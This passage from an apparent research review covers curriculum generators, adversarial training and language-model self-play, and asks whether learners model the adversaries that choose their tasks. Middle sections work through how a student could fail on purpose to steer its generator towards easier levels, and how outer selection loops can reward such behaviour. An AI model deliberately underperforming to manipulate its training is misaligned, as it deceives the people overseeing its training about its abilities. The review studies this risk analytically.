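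Another experiment gave the student 64 levers, only one of which was correct, and the generator decided whether the student could see which one. On visible levels, the correct lever earned 1 and any other earned −1. On hidden levels, these rewards were ten times as large. A random guess on a hidden level earns 10/64 − 630/64 = −9.69 on average, while the best possible return is 10, so the regret is 19.69. On a visible level, the regret can't exceed 2. Replay trained its students almost only on hidden levels. On those levels they chose correctly about one time in 64, which is the best anyone could do, but they also failed when they could see the correct lever. Their policy was effectively random but still met the minimax regret standard.

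Beukman and colleagues designed these tasks to make some regret unavoidable. They acknowledge that stagnation has not been a major problem in most earlier benchmarks. One reason they give is that a single policy can often do well on every level. Another is that the imperfect regret measures in existing methods can make the problem less severe.

Imperfect estimates don't always help, however. PAIRED's estimate can be positive even when the antagonist and the student are equally skilled. If both guess at random in four episodes of the same T-maze, the antagonist's best return averages 15/16 − 1/16 = 0.875 and the student's returns average zero, so the generator's average reward is 0.875.

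Knowing how often the generator produces each level helps the student most when several levels fit its history. A regret-maximising generator moves towards such levels, which gives the student many chances to exploit any lasting bias in those frequencies. There is no such bias at equilibrium, but the generator may well be away from equilibrium during much of training.

To prevent stagnation, Beukman and colleagues propose a stricter objective, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, and build a policy for it in rounds. The first round is the usual game, which yields a minimax regret policy and the set of levels on which the generator has settled, such as the two T-mazes. The next round removes those levels. The generator then maximises regret over the remaining levels, and the student can change its behaviour only after histories that could not occur on the removed levels. The rounds continue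 until the generator has used every level. They prove that the policy keeps its minimax regret guarantee throughout. In each round, the student's largest regret on the levels left at the start of that round does not rise.

Their algorithm, ReMiDi, approximates this with a small number of rounds, each with its own store of levels. It trained students on T-mazes and then on ordinary mazes, and they solved more of the test mazes. In the lever game, its students always chose the correct lever when they could see it and guessed as well as possible when they couldn't. In a simulated walking task, the generator could either disturb an ant-shaped robot's movements or require an arbitrary action that the robot had no way to identify. In undisturbed walking, the robot scored 257 after training with ReMiDi and −50 after ordinary replay. ReMiDi requires computing whether a given history could have come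 from one of the removed levels. Beukman and colleagues could do this exactly in their tasks but expect it to be impractical in others.

The refined policy provably acts consistently with a rational player who believes that a regret-maximising generator chose the levels. When a history fits both a T-maze and a level from a later round, the student does what it would do in the T-maze. An observer could reasonably say that this student expects an adversary, but the proof concerns only its behaviour, and freezing old responses could produce the same behaviour without any representation of the generator.

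### Adversaries between the two settings

Many training methods fall between a generator that finishes the level before play begins and a rival that responds to every move. The most important difference for the student is whether the adversary's choices depend on the student's actions while the student can still respond to those choices. An adversary can act inside the game without reacting to the student in this way.

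Asymmetric self-play is one such method. As Dennis and colleagues describe it, a demonstrator learns to complete the simplest task that the learner cannot yet complete, which ensures that the task is possible. Although the demonstrator acts in an existing environment instead of building a new one, it still gives the learner a fixed task, so the learner has as little reason as a maze student to predict an opponent's reactions during its attempt.

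In Dennis and colleagues' experiment with a hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the adversary applies extra torques to the robot's joints at every time step. According to the paper's appendix, the adversary observes only the time step, so it cannot react to the robot's state. In PAIRED's version, the student and the antagonist also receive the same torques. The sequence of torques is therefore a level that unfolds over time. A student might benefit from regularities in the sequence, but it could not feint to draw a push in the wrong direction.

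The hopper experiment also compared two payoffs for the adversary with the same timing. One adversary was rewarded for lowering the student's return. Once it reached full strength, it made the task unsolvable and the student's reward fell to zero. The other maximised regret and kept the task feasible, and its students coped better with changed physical conditions. So an adversary that cannot react during the episode can still ruin training if its payoff is wrong.

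In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017), the adversary's pushes do respond to the student. The student controls a simulated body, and the adversary pushes on parts of it. At each step, both observe the state and act at the same time. The adversary's reward is minus the student's. The student first learns for a while against a fixed adversary, then the adversary learns against a fixed student, and the two keep alternating.

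In one task, the student moves a cart to balance a pole on top of it. When the cart is still and the pole is leaning, the adversary pushes the pole to make it lean further. When the cart is moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushes in the direction of travel, so the pole will fall unless the cart speeds up further. Pushing the other way would be less effective, because the student could steady the pole by slowing down. The student's earlier actions therefore influence which push it gets next, and it could exploit this, for example by avoiding speeds at which a push is hard to counter.

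This still doesn't require the student to represent an adversary. While the adversary's policy is fixed, its pushes depend only on the state and some randomness, so to the student they are like another law of physics. The student could learn that fast carts tend to get pushed forward without representing whatever pushes them. Pinto and colleagues warn that a student could overfit to an adversary that never changed, and they keep training the adversary partly for this reason.

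Students trained with an adversary generally did better than ordinarily trained ones, both against new adversaries trained to exploit them and when the mass of the robots or the friction of the ground changed. Their success against new adversaries could partly reflect knowledge of how such adversaries push. That knowledge can't easily explain how they coped with a heavier body, which suggests that much of the benefit was general robustness.

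A reactive adversary can also become too strong. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) says that in this kind of training the adversary can learn faster than the student, which makes its disturbances too aggressive and training unstable. Pinto and colleagues mention the extreme case, in which an adversary with enough force can always prevent success. Even a perfect model of that adversary would not help the student, because no response would succeed.

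A game of hide-and-seek can combine level design and reaction in one episode. Suppose the hiders can move boxes and block doorways while the seekers wait, and then both teams move freely. The hiders design a level during this preparation phase and can respond to the seekers afterwards, so a seeker may gain by running towards one door and then turning to another. Unlike a regret-maximising generator, the hiders gain nothing from leaving the seekers a way to win. An experimenter could train some seekers against hiders that stay still after the preparation phase and others against hiders that keep moving. Any difference in how well the two groups predicted the hiders' reactions would come from the second phase.

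*MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, 2023) combines a level selector with a fully active opponent. The students play two competitive two-player games, grid-based laser tag and car racing. Their opponents are frozen copies of the student from earlier in training. For each opponent, MAESTRO keeps a separate store of levels on which the student had high regret against that opponent. The opponents have to stay frozen because a regret score goes out of date if the opponent keeps learning.

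For each episode, MAESTRO favours the opponent whose store contains the level with the highest estimated regret, but gives every other opponent a small chance of being picked. With ten opponents and a minimum probability of 1% each, the favoured opponent is picked 91% of the time. As in robust Prioritized Level Replay, MAESTRO then either replays a level, here from the chosen opponent's store, or generates a new random one. As training goes on, it adds frozen copies of the student to the set of opponents.

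MAESTRO chooses the level and the opponent together because how hard an opponent is depends on the level. Samvelyan and colleagues suggest that an empty arena may be hardest against an opponent that attacks head-on, while winding corridors may be hardest against a defensive one. In their made-up example with three opponents and four levels, pairing the opponent and the level that each have the highest average regret gives a regret of 0.4. Another pair has a regret of 0.6, but choosing the opponent and level separately would miss it.

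A MAESTRO student thus has different reasons to model its two adversaries. The opponent can react during the episode, so it may help to feint and to predict its responses. The selector adapts during training but makes its choice before each episode begins. Within an episode, the student can use only patterns in the selector's choices, such as which opponents it tends to pair with which levels. A student might learn, for example, that an empty arena usually means an aggressive opponent, and prepare for an attack before seeing anyone. It could learn such a prior over pairs of levels and opponents without having learned that the selector favours high regret.

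Samvelyan and colleagues report that MAESTRO's students were more robust than those from other curriculum methods on human-designed levels against unfamiliar opponents, and could outperform specialists trained directly on the target level. These results don't measure how much the students modelled either adversary. In theory, a student that could see the whole game would end up playing an equilibrium strategy on every level, which would be safe without a model of any particular opponent. An experimenter could test for modelling directly by probing a single MAESTRO student's memory for both the opponent's next move and the selector's usual pairings. Both measurements would come from the same trained network, so differences between agents could not explain why one adversary was easier to decode than the other.

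## Whether a student can gain by anticipating how the generator adapts

A generator that finishes each level before play begins can still respond to the student between episodes, so the student's behaviour can change its later training. Obando-Ceron and colleagues point out that a fixed curriculum rule can therefore produce different levels for different learners. They have accidental influence in mind. For example, a student whose network has deteriorated gets different scores and so may get different levels. Whether a student would learn to use this influence depends on what its training rewards and what it remembers from one level to the next.

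### Why the usual student has no reason to try

The usual student's updates credit an action only with return from the same level. Its memory resets at the start of every episode, so it can't recall the last level or how it did there. It also never sees the scores the generator recorded.

A hypothetical example with two episodes shows why the credit matters most. If the student solves the first maze, it gets a return of 0.5, but the second maze is then hard and yields 0.3. If it fails the first maze, the second is easy and yields 0.9.

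| First episode | First return | Second maze | Second return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the maze | 0.5 | Hard | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Fails on purpose | 0 | Easy | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A student trained on its total reward across both episodes would do better to fail the first maze. The usual student is trained on each episode separately. In the first episode, solving the maze earns 0.5 and failing earns 0, so training reinforces whatever solved it. In the second, training reinforces whatever works best on the maze the student is given. No update credits the earlier failure for the easy second maze.

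*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) contains a similar argument about a single task, in a setup where one program sets coding problems and another solves them. If the setter scrambles the code so thoroughly that the solver can't understand it, the solver's best response is to do nothing, because it has no incentive to make the code worse, though it could. The argument would fail if the solver's reward included later problems and a worse result on this one made them easier.

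### Whether failure brings easier levels

The example assumed that failing leads to an easier maze, which is true only of some generators. *Learning with AMIGo* (2020) describes a teacher that sets goals for a student. The teacher earns a reward when the student needs more than a threshold number of steps to reach the goal, and a penalty when the student gets there faster or never arrives. A student that kept failing at distant goals would push this teacher towards nearer ones. One version also raises the threshold after a certain number of successes, so failing would delay that increase too. Reaching the goal slowly might work even better than failing, because a student that reached an easy goal just after the threshold would complete it and also earn the teacher a reward for setting it.

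In *Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments* (2025), the teacher instead learns to lower the student's return. In a navigation test with four tasks of increasing difficulty, it chose tasks more often when the student failed them and less often once the student had mastered them. If such a teacher always picked the student's worst task, the student could never gain by failing on purpose, because it would always get its lowest return across the tasks, and doing worse on any task can't raise that minimum.

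The published method also gives the teacher an entropy bonus, a reward for spreading its choices over many tasks, so a student can gain slightly by doing worse on easy tasks. Suppose the student earns 0.9 on an easy task and 0.3 on a hard one, and the bonus has a weight of 0.1. The teacher's best strategy is to choose the easy task about 0.25% of the time, which gives the student an average of 0.301. If the student let its return on the easy task fall to 0.45, the teacher would choose that task 18% of the time and the student's average would rise to 0.327. The paper also reports that the teacher went back to basic tasks when progress stalled. A student that stalled on purpose might therefore get easier work, although the teacher's objective rewards low student returns rather than easy tasks.

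Deliberate failure can raise a student's return much more against a regret-maximising generator. Suppose an easy maze allows a return of 0.9, which the student can get every time, while a hard maze allows 0.6 and the student currently gets 0.3. A student that always tries its best has a regret of 0 on the easy maze and 0.3 on the hard one, so the generator picks the hard maze. If the student instead fails slightly more than a third of its attempts at the easy maze, its average return drops to just under 0.6 and its regret rises to just over 0.3. The generator then switches to the easy maze, and the student gets nearly twice the return it got on the hard one.

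This works because when two levels have equal regret, the student earns more on the one with the higher best achievable return. The student's two policies have almost the same largest regret, so the minimax regret standard barely distinguishes them. A single failure would bring the easy maze back but would not be enough, because the two episodes would yield 0 + 0.9, against 0.9 + 0.3 for solving the maze and moving on. The advantage would also disappear if the student could learn the hard maze, because solving it properly would earn 0.6 as well.

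Actual generators estimate regret, and the two estimates that Jiang and colleagues use for replay may respond to failure in opposite ways. Positive value loss ignores outcomes that fall short of the student's prediction, so a maze that the student unexpectedly fails gets a low score and drops down the replay list. The other estimate compares the student's best result on a level with its current prediction. Repeated failure lowers the prediction but not the best result, so an easy maze that the student once solved would move up the list. These effects follow from the formulas, but no experiment here tested whether a student exploits them.

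### Giving the student its past scores or a lasting memory

A student that knew its past scores could predict the generator better without having any reason to influence it. In the earlier example with two corridors, the student scores 0.964 if it tries the corridor with the goal first and 0.892 otherwise. Suppose that after the student does badly on a level with an eastern goal, the generator puts the next goal in the east 80% of the time, and after any other result it chooses east or west with equal probability. If the student knew its last level and score, it could go east after such a bad result and average 0.950, compared with 0.928 for guessing. It would have learned how the generator's choices depend on its own results, which is a simple adaptation model. But it would gain nothing by failing on purpose if its updates still credited only the current level.

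A memory that lasted from one level to the next would serve the same purpose, because the student could keep its own record of levels and results. If training also credited actions with the return from later levels, failing on purpose could raise the student's total return. The student would in effect be playing one long episode made up of many levels, with an adversary that reacts partway through. It might then discover the strategy by trial and error through ordinary reinforcement learning.

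Discounting could still prevent this. If rewards lose 0.5% of their weight with each step of delay, a reward 250 steps away is worth about 29% as much as an immediate one. A student that failed the first maze by running out a 250-step time limit would then value the 0.9 from the easy maze at no more than 0.26, which is less than the 0.5 it gave up.

Human students do remember earlier tasks and may care about later ones. *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling* (2025) warns that adaptive teaching software may underestimate students who answer quickly and at random, and then give them tasks that are too easy. This shows how a curriculum can respond to misleading failures, but it isn't evidence that the students wanted easier work.

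### When an outer loop selects whole training runs

Even if each student's own updates ignore later levels, a second process that compares whole training runs and copies the best ones could favour students whose failures happened to bring them easier levels. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied the general problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, a term for changes in a learner's inputs caused by its own behaviour. They call an incentive to cause such a shift hidden if acting on it would improve performance but the learner would not learn to do so, even with unlimited training. If failing would bring the usual maze student easier levels, its incentive to fail is hidden in this sense.

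Two small tests check whether a learner tries to improve its later inputs, and it passes if it doesn't. In the first, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers with a mean of zero, and its loss is the squared error. Predicting zero for both minimizes the expected error in the current round. But predicting more than 0.5 for one number removes all the randomness from the other in the next round. This raises the expected error by at least 0.25 now and lowers it by the other number's variance in the next round.

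In the second test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round, while one that always defects earns −0.5. But defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward, and training counts only that reward, so the agent should learn to defect.

Ordinary learners passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a form of meta-learning, in which an outer process adjusts how the learners learn. It trains many learners at once and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. It also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often failed, even though the performance measure had not changed and each learner's own updates still ignored the future.

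Some failed even when selection happened after every step, so a longer time horizon can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also responds to a correlation between cooperation and reward, because an agent that is cooperating now has probably just cooperated and so earns more than one that has just defected. They tested the two explanations separately. When the outer loop instead maximised total reward over each interval, agents cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step. A Q-learning agent, which estimates the average reward of each action, had no outer loop but learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. These runs began with one invented memory of defection and an initial state of cooperation. Without this unusual start, the agent always learned to defect.

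The Q-learning result makes it harder to test whether a student models how the generator adapts. A student might seem to give up return for the sake of later levels when its training has only picked up a correlation between its recent behaviour and the levels it gets. The student usually studied in environment design is probably less prone to this, because its training algorithm belongs to the same family as REINFORCE, which passed the prisoner's dilemma test when there was no outer loop.

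Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which rotates learners among copies of the environment so that a different learner benefits from any sacrifice. In both tests, it reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary learners. One exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With context swapping, no Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time.

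Context swapping did not work in Krueger and colleagues' third experiment, a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Recommending an article increased readers' interest in its topic and affected how likely readers of their type were to return. Population-based training with 20 recommenders made them accurate sooner, but also changed readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. When compared at the same accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training only above 60% accuracy. Krueger and colleagues think context swapping was unsuitable here because the copies of the environment diverge and may come to require different behaviour.

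In these settings, as with a level generator, a learner can give up something now and get better inputs later. But in the two small tests the effect is certain and arrives on the next step. The prisoner's dilemma agent also has only one adjustable number. A maze student might have to fail in particular ways over many episodes before its generator responded, and selection could favour such a student only if the easier levels arrived before the next comparison of runs. The tests also have no adversary whose reward rises when the learner does worse.

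With a level generator, the effect of selection would depend on which scores it used and whether runs shared a generator. If each run had its own generator and selection were based on training returns, runs with easier mazes would have an advantage. If selection were based on scores on a fixed set of test mazes, easier training would bring no direct benefit and might well do harm. If all runs shared one generator, a student that failed on purpose would make the levels easier for its competitors too. Context swapping between separate generators might fail as it did with the news service, because the generators would adapt to different students and become less alike.

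A literature search found no replications or extensions of these tests, so it is unknown whether an outer loop would make a student paired with a level generator fail deliberately.

### Slow designers and fast replay

How much one failure changes later levels depends on how fast the generator adapts. Jiang and colleagues describe PAIRED's designer as inherently slow because it changes only through small gradient updates to its network's weights. Replay can respond after a single episode by reordering its list of levels. In their maze experiments, PAIRED's levels slowly grew more complex and eventually matched the complexity replay had reached in a fraction of the updates. Students trained with replay for less than 250 million steps outperformed PAIRED's students trained for 3 billion.

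A designer that adapts slowly is easier to predict, since its next levels will look much like its recent ones. The student needs to know only how often each kind of level has appeared recently, and modelling the designer's response would add little. In the two-episode example, the student loses 0.5 by failing and gets 0.6 more from an easy maze than from a hard one. If a failure raised the chance of an easy maze by only one percentage point, the student would gain 0.006 on average in each later episode. The change would have to last 84 episodes to make up for the failure.

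A single result can change replay's choice of levels more than it changes PAIRED's. With the maze settings described earlier, the top-ranked level gets about 70% of replays, so if half of all episodes are replays, it comes up about 35% of the time. A student that could push an easy maze to the top would probably see it again soon. But to predict the next level well, it would need to know the scores of all the other levels, which it never sees. A model of how the generator adapts could therefore be more useful against replay than against PAIRED, though it is harder to learn. This is an inference from how the methods work, because Jiang and colleagues did not measure how well a student could predict either one.

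PAIRED's designer can also become predictable because its training fails. Mediratta and colleagues observe that the designer has to set more than 169 parameters of a maze before it receives any reward, and that it often settles too early on a narrow range of designs. In one set of experiments, its mazes became sparser as training went on. In another, which limited mazes to 25 blocks, PAIRED's students solved 24% of their attempts at 12 test mazes. Adding an entropy bonus for the designer and both students raised this to 45%, and also training the protagonist to copy the antagonist raised it to 59%, close to the 64% of robust Prioritized Level Replay. A narrow range of designs makes a prior over levels more accurate, but the student learns nothing from it about how the designer would respond if the student changed its behaviour.

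Mediratta and colleagues also traced how PAIRED failed at car racing. The designer shaped each track by placing 12 control points, and early in training it found tracks that the antagonist could drive and the protagonist could not. The protagonist never recovered. After about 2 million steps the tracks became much simpler, since simple tracks were enough to maintain the gap between the two students' performance. After 5 million steps the protagonist still couldn't drive simple round tracks that the antagonist, trained with the same algorithm and data, could drive easily. Adding an entropy bonus prevented this collapse, and results were best when the two students also learned to copy each other. Jiang and colleagues had earlier reduced the problem by adding replay to PAIRED, but their students still did worse than students trained on random tracks.

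The protagonist did not benefit from the easier tracks in this breakdown, and its returns stayed below the antagonist's. Its failure still looks deliberate from the outside, because it keeps failing while the tracks get easier. To establish deliberate failure, an experimenter would need to show that the student can solve the levels it fails, and that it does solve them when its scores no longer affect later levels.

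### Opponent shaping

Research on opponent shaping studies agents that learn to influence how other agents learn, as a student would have to do to steer its generator. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) describes two main approaches. One, best known from LOLA, includes the opponent's next update in the agent's own calculations. It requires knowledge of the opponent's learning rule and accounts for only the immediate effect. This approach would suit PAIRED's designer better than replay, because replay reorders a list instead of following a gradient.

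The other approach treats a series of episodes as one larger game in which the opponent updates. SHAPER, an agent of this type, keeps its memory across episodes so that it can track how its opponent changes. Unlike the usual student, a maze student trained this way would remember earlier episodes and learn how its actions affect rewards in later ones.

Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted this second approach to a small language model. Two copies of the model played simple games in series of five episodes, each with 20 rounds. The ordinary learner updated after every episode, while the shaper updated only after the whole series, using its total reward. The shaper's prompt also included how often each outcome had occurred. In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other. The shaper could steer an ordinary learner towards outcomes that favoured the shaper,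 in this game and in two other competitive ones. So an agent can learn to exploit another's updates by observing only the moves in the game. But these games have two actions per player, and the opponent's responses show up within 20 rounds.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies another method, Advantage Alignment, to a problem that doesn't involve curricula. The agent favours actions that help another player when its past actions have turned out better than expected, and actions that hurt that player when its past actions have turned out worse. A student that treated its generator this way would allow more regret on easy levels and less on hard ones. The student that fails a third of its easy mazes does something similar.

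A search for 2025 and 2026 work applying opponent shaping to curricula found no study in which a student learns to influence its generator. Two recent methods instead reward the generator for influencing the student. *CompassPlay* (2026) trains one language model to write tasks and another, or the same one, to solve them. The task writer's reward depends on whether training on a task would move the solver's weights in a direction that also improves it on a set of reference problems. With this reward, average accuracy was 1.5 percentage points higher on coding and 2.7 points higher on mathematics than with a reward based on difficulty. *INFUSER* (2026) also rewards a generator for its influence on the solver's updates, aiming to help the solver rather than fool it.

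In *CompassPlay*, the solver earns reward only for correct answers, so it has no incentive to influence the task writer, but it still could. In the coding experiments, the writer receives a fixed penalty for any task that the solver fails on every attempt, so a solver that always failed one kind of task would push the writer towards other kinds.

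## Language models that write and solve their own tasks

*CompassPlay* and *INFUSER* use language models both to write tasks and to solve them. In such systems, the proposer writes the tasks and so acts as the generator, while the solver is the student. Using language models changes the question of opponent modelling in three ways.

A task is now a text written for a purpose, and readers often use that purpose to interpret it. Suppose a word problem gives a train's speed (20 metres a second), the train's length (200 metres) and the length of a tunnel (1,000 metres), and asks how long the train takes to pass through. A solver that ignores the train's length gets 50 seconds. It might correct its answer to 60 by inferring that the writer included the length because the answer depends on it. That inference uses a simple goal model, in which the writer wants the question to be answerable and includes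 what the reader needs. A proposer rewarded for the solver's mistakes might add irrelevant numbers, and the same inference would then mislead the solver.

The second is pretraining. A maze student starts with random weights, so it can learn about its generator only from that generator's levels. A language model has already learned to predict a large amount of text, including exams, trick questions and advice on how examiners think. A solver that reasons about its proposer may therefore have had that ability before adversarial training began. To show that adversarial training produced the ability, an experimenter would have to compare the solver with the same model before that training, and with a copy trained on tasks from another source.

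Finally, the same network often writes and solves the tasks, using a different prompt for each role. Its weights therefore contain the generator's policy, whereas a maze student could learn about that policy only from finished levels. The network might use this policy when it solves tasks, much as OpenAI Five could predict an enemy that was a copy of itself. But it may not, because the solver's prompt may produce quite different behaviour from the proposer's, and training doesn't directly reward the network for connecting the two.

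### A hint in place of an antagonist

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies PAIRED's idea of regret to language models. A single network writes environments as Python programs and then acts in them. Each program has one function that starts an episode and another that takes the solver's action and returns the next observation and any reward. An environment can be a puzzle, a simulated experiment or a set of office tools backed by a database.

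For each environment, the proposer also writes a hint of a few sentences, which should give the key insight but not the answer. The solver plays 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it, and the difference serves as an estimate of regret:

regret estimate = average return with the hint − average return without it

The solver with the hint takes the place of PAIRED's antagonist. In one audio task, the hint raised the average return from 0.30 to 0.65, so the estimated regret was 0.35. Like true regret, the estimate is zero for both impossible and mastered environments.

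In training, however, this estimate makes up only 40% of the proposer's reward. The other 60% depends on how often the solver wins without the hint, and is highest when it wins between 40% and 60% of the time. A task that the solver wins half the time therefore earns the proposer 0.6 even if the hint makes no difference, and the regret estimate can add at most 0.4.

The solver sees an opening description and the response to each of its actions, but not the program or the proposer's reward. It learns only from episodes without the hint. Liu and colleagues describe the environments as fully observed, but in their main runs on games they prompt the proposer to hide part of the state, which the solver has to uncover over several turns. The solver is then in much the same position as a student that sees only a small patch of its maze, and has a similar reason to learn what its generator usually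 hides.

The audio task shows how such knowledge could help. The hint narrowed the search to a range of settings that the solver otherwise reached only after repeated failures. The proposer had chosen that range when it wrote the program, so a solver that had learned which ranges its proposer usually chose might have started there without the hint. It would need only a prior over tasks, not knowledge of the proposer's goal.

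The proposer revealed less as training went on. Among 473 physics environments from one run, the share that printed the governing formula at the start fell from 25% to 5%. The proposer's instructions stayed the same, so Liu and colleagues attribute the change to its training. At first, the solver worked out a complete answer in advance and couldn't recover when the environment rejected it. By step 300, it gathered evidence before deriving anything. Gathering evidence first is sensible whenever something is hidden, no matter who hid it, so this change isn't evidence that the solver was modelling the proposer.

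An appendix analyses an idealized version of the game in which every environment is valid, a hint raises any policy to the best return achievable without one, and a single policy could match the hinted solver in every environment without hints. Under these assumptions, at every pure Nash equilibrium (one in which the solver settles on a single policy), the solver is optimal in every valid environment. The proposer then earns zero whatever it writes, so it can choose any environments, and the solver gains nothing by predicting its choice. The T-mazes of Beukman and colleagues would violate the last assumption, because no single policy is best in both mazes when they look the same. Other environments with hidden state can violate it in the same way, and then a prior over tasks could still be useful.

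Liu and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3, a family of openly available models. The largest, with 30 billion parameters, improved from 50.2 to 58.3 on average across eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, coding and reasoning. The same model reached 53.0 when trained on the best fixed set of environments. A separate run with tool-use environments raised the score on ACEBench-Agent, which tests the use of software tools over several steps, by 13.9 points.

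These gains don't depend on an accurate measure of regret. The two smaller models' averages rose by more than five points even though their estimated regret was below zero for long stretches, which can happen when hints mislead the solver. The largest model still reached 55.9 when the researchers replaced the reward with one based on how far the solver's success differed from its recent average. We can therefore infer little from the benchmark results about whether the solver faced a true regret maximiser, and even less about whether it modelled one.

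One failed variant of SPADE did produce a very predictable proposer. SPADE normally gives the proposer a document from a large text collection as a starting point for each environment. Without these documents, the proposer at one stage wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row. A prior over tasks would have been very accurate in that case, as it was when PAIRED's designer settled on a narrow range of mazes.

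### Regret or medium difficulty

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, also train a single network in both roles, but on shorter tasks about Python programs. Each task involves a program, an input and the resulting output. In deduction tasks, the solver gets the program and the input and predicts the output. In abduction tasks, it gets the program and the output and finds an input that produces that output. In induction tasks, it gets some pairs of inputs and outputs, along with a message from the proposer, and writes a program that must also work on pairs it hasn't been given. Python checks the answers.

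Let *s* be the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. The proposer's reward is

reward = 1 − *s* if 0 < *s* < 1, and 0 otherwise

Every task has a correct answer, so the best achievable success rate is 1, and the solver's regret is 1 − *s* if each success counts as 1. The proposer's reward equals this regret except when the solver never succeeds, in which case regret is highest but the proposer earns nothing. Zhao and colleagues say they aim for moderate difficulty, but the proposer earns 0.875 for a task the solver gets right once in eight attempts and only 0.5 for one it gets right half the time.

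The induction tasks give the solver an unusually direct reason to think about the proposer. Suppose the visible pairs turn 0 into 0 and 2 into 4. Doubling and squaring both fit, but they give different results for 3. The message is supposed to settle such cases, so the solver has to work out what the proposer meant. However, Zhao and colleagues put no constraints on the message, and the proposer gets a higher reward when the solver usually fails but sometimes succeeds. A vague or misleading message could therefore increase the proposer's reward.

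In Hu and colleagues' terms for Hanabi, the pairs are grounded information, while the message's value depends on the sender's policy. A solver that modeled the proposer's incentive might rely more on the pairs. This follows from the rules of the system, but the paper's main experiments measure benchmark scores, not whether messages became misleading or whether solvers learned to rely on them less. A coding model with 7 billion parameters improved from 40.2 to 50.4 on a combined average for code and mathematics, 1.8 points above the previous best model of its kind, which had trained on human-selected tasks.

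Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start from one base model but turn it into two separate networks, which train in alternation. The proposer writes mathematics questions and the solver answers each of them ten times. There is no program to check the answers, so the most common answer counts as correct. If *p* is the share of answers that agree with it, the proposer's reward is

reward = 1 − 2·|*p* − ½|

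less a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half of the answers agree. The solver then trains on questions where between three and seven of the ten answers agreed.

Treating the most common answer as correct also affects what the solver gains by understanding the proposer. Suppose the proposer intended one reading of a question, but six of the ten answers followed another. Training will then reinforce the reading that the proposer didn't intend. The solver does best by giving the answer its earlier version gave most often, so the proposer's intention matters only to the extent that the earlier version followed it.

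After three rounds, the average score of a model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics benchmarks had risen by 6.49 points. Questions from an untrained proposer had already raised it from 42.6 to 45.0, so part of the gain came from practice on generated questions that were not adapted to the solver. Further rounds eventually made every model worse. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, began to decline after the first round, and Huang and colleagues found that larger models declined later. *Dr. Zero* (2026) follows a similar plan for models that answer questions by searching. It also starts the proposer and solver from the same base model, and it rewards the proposer less for simple questions as the solver improves.

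The table compares the three proposers' rewards for a task that an ideal solver would always get right.

| Solver's success rate | Regret | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | – | 0.40 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.38 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For R-Zero, the success rate is the share of answers that match the most common answer, so it can't be zero. The R-Zero figures leave out the penalty for repetition. The SPADE figures assume that the solver always succeeds with the hint, that the regret estimate needs no rescaling, and that the reward for medium difficulty falls to zero at success rates of 0% and 100%.

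Absolute Zero's proposer reward follows regret, except on tasks the solver never gets right. R-Zero rewards medium difficulty, and SPADE uses a mixture that leans towards medium difficulty. A solver that learned one proposer's goal would therefore make wrong predictions about another. For example, a solver that expected its proposer to look for tasks the solver nearly always fails would be right about Absolute Zero but wrong about R-Zero.

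### A designer that competes with programs

In *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), the language model GPT-5.2 writes both the levels and the agents that act in them. The agents are Python programs rather than language models. The levels include mazes with keys and locked doors, two-dimensional navigation among obstacles, and simulated city driving.

In each round, GPT-5.2 proposes several revised versions of the current program, and the method keeps the one that does best on the latest level. It then tests every stored program on every stored level, averaging over 100 episodes, and chooses how often to use each program so that the lowest average on any level is as high as possible. Suppose one program succeeds 100% of the time on level A and 20% on level B, while another succeeds 40% of the time on A and 80% on B. Using the first program a third of the time and the second for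 the rest averages 60% on both levels, which is better than either program's worst result alone.

GPT-5.2 next writes several variations of the current level, and the method keeps the one where this mixture of programs does worst, so the designer is minimising return. Sygkounas and colleagues acknowledge that such a designer can produce unsolvable levels, and they suggest regret as a future alternative. In the maze experiments, they use handwritten checks to confirm that each level is feasible.

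COvolve separates acting in a level from learning about the designer. A route-planning program stays the same between episodes and can use only what its code contains, so any prior it had over levels would be visible in the code. For example, the program might search the far corner first because earlier levels had put the goal there. The model that writes the programs could have more information about the designer, particularly since it also writes the levels. But the mixture protects against every stored level at once, which reduces the need to predict which one will come next.

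### What the solver knows about its proposer

The main experiments with SPADE, Absolute Zero and R-Zero measure benchmark scores and, in some cases, how varied or difficult the tasks are. None of them tests whether the solver models its proposer. A solver could get the same benchmark score whether or not it does, so these scores, like scores on human-designed mazes, can't be used to tell.

Shared weights would also make a positive result hard to interpret. If a solver trained with SPADE could identify which of two environments its proposer was more likely to write, it might have learned this by playing hundreds of environments, or it might be using what the network learned while writing them. R-Zero uses separate networks, so its solver never trains as a proposer. But both networks began as the same model, so the solver might still predict the proposer's tasks from the tasks it would write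 itself.

### Self-play on games

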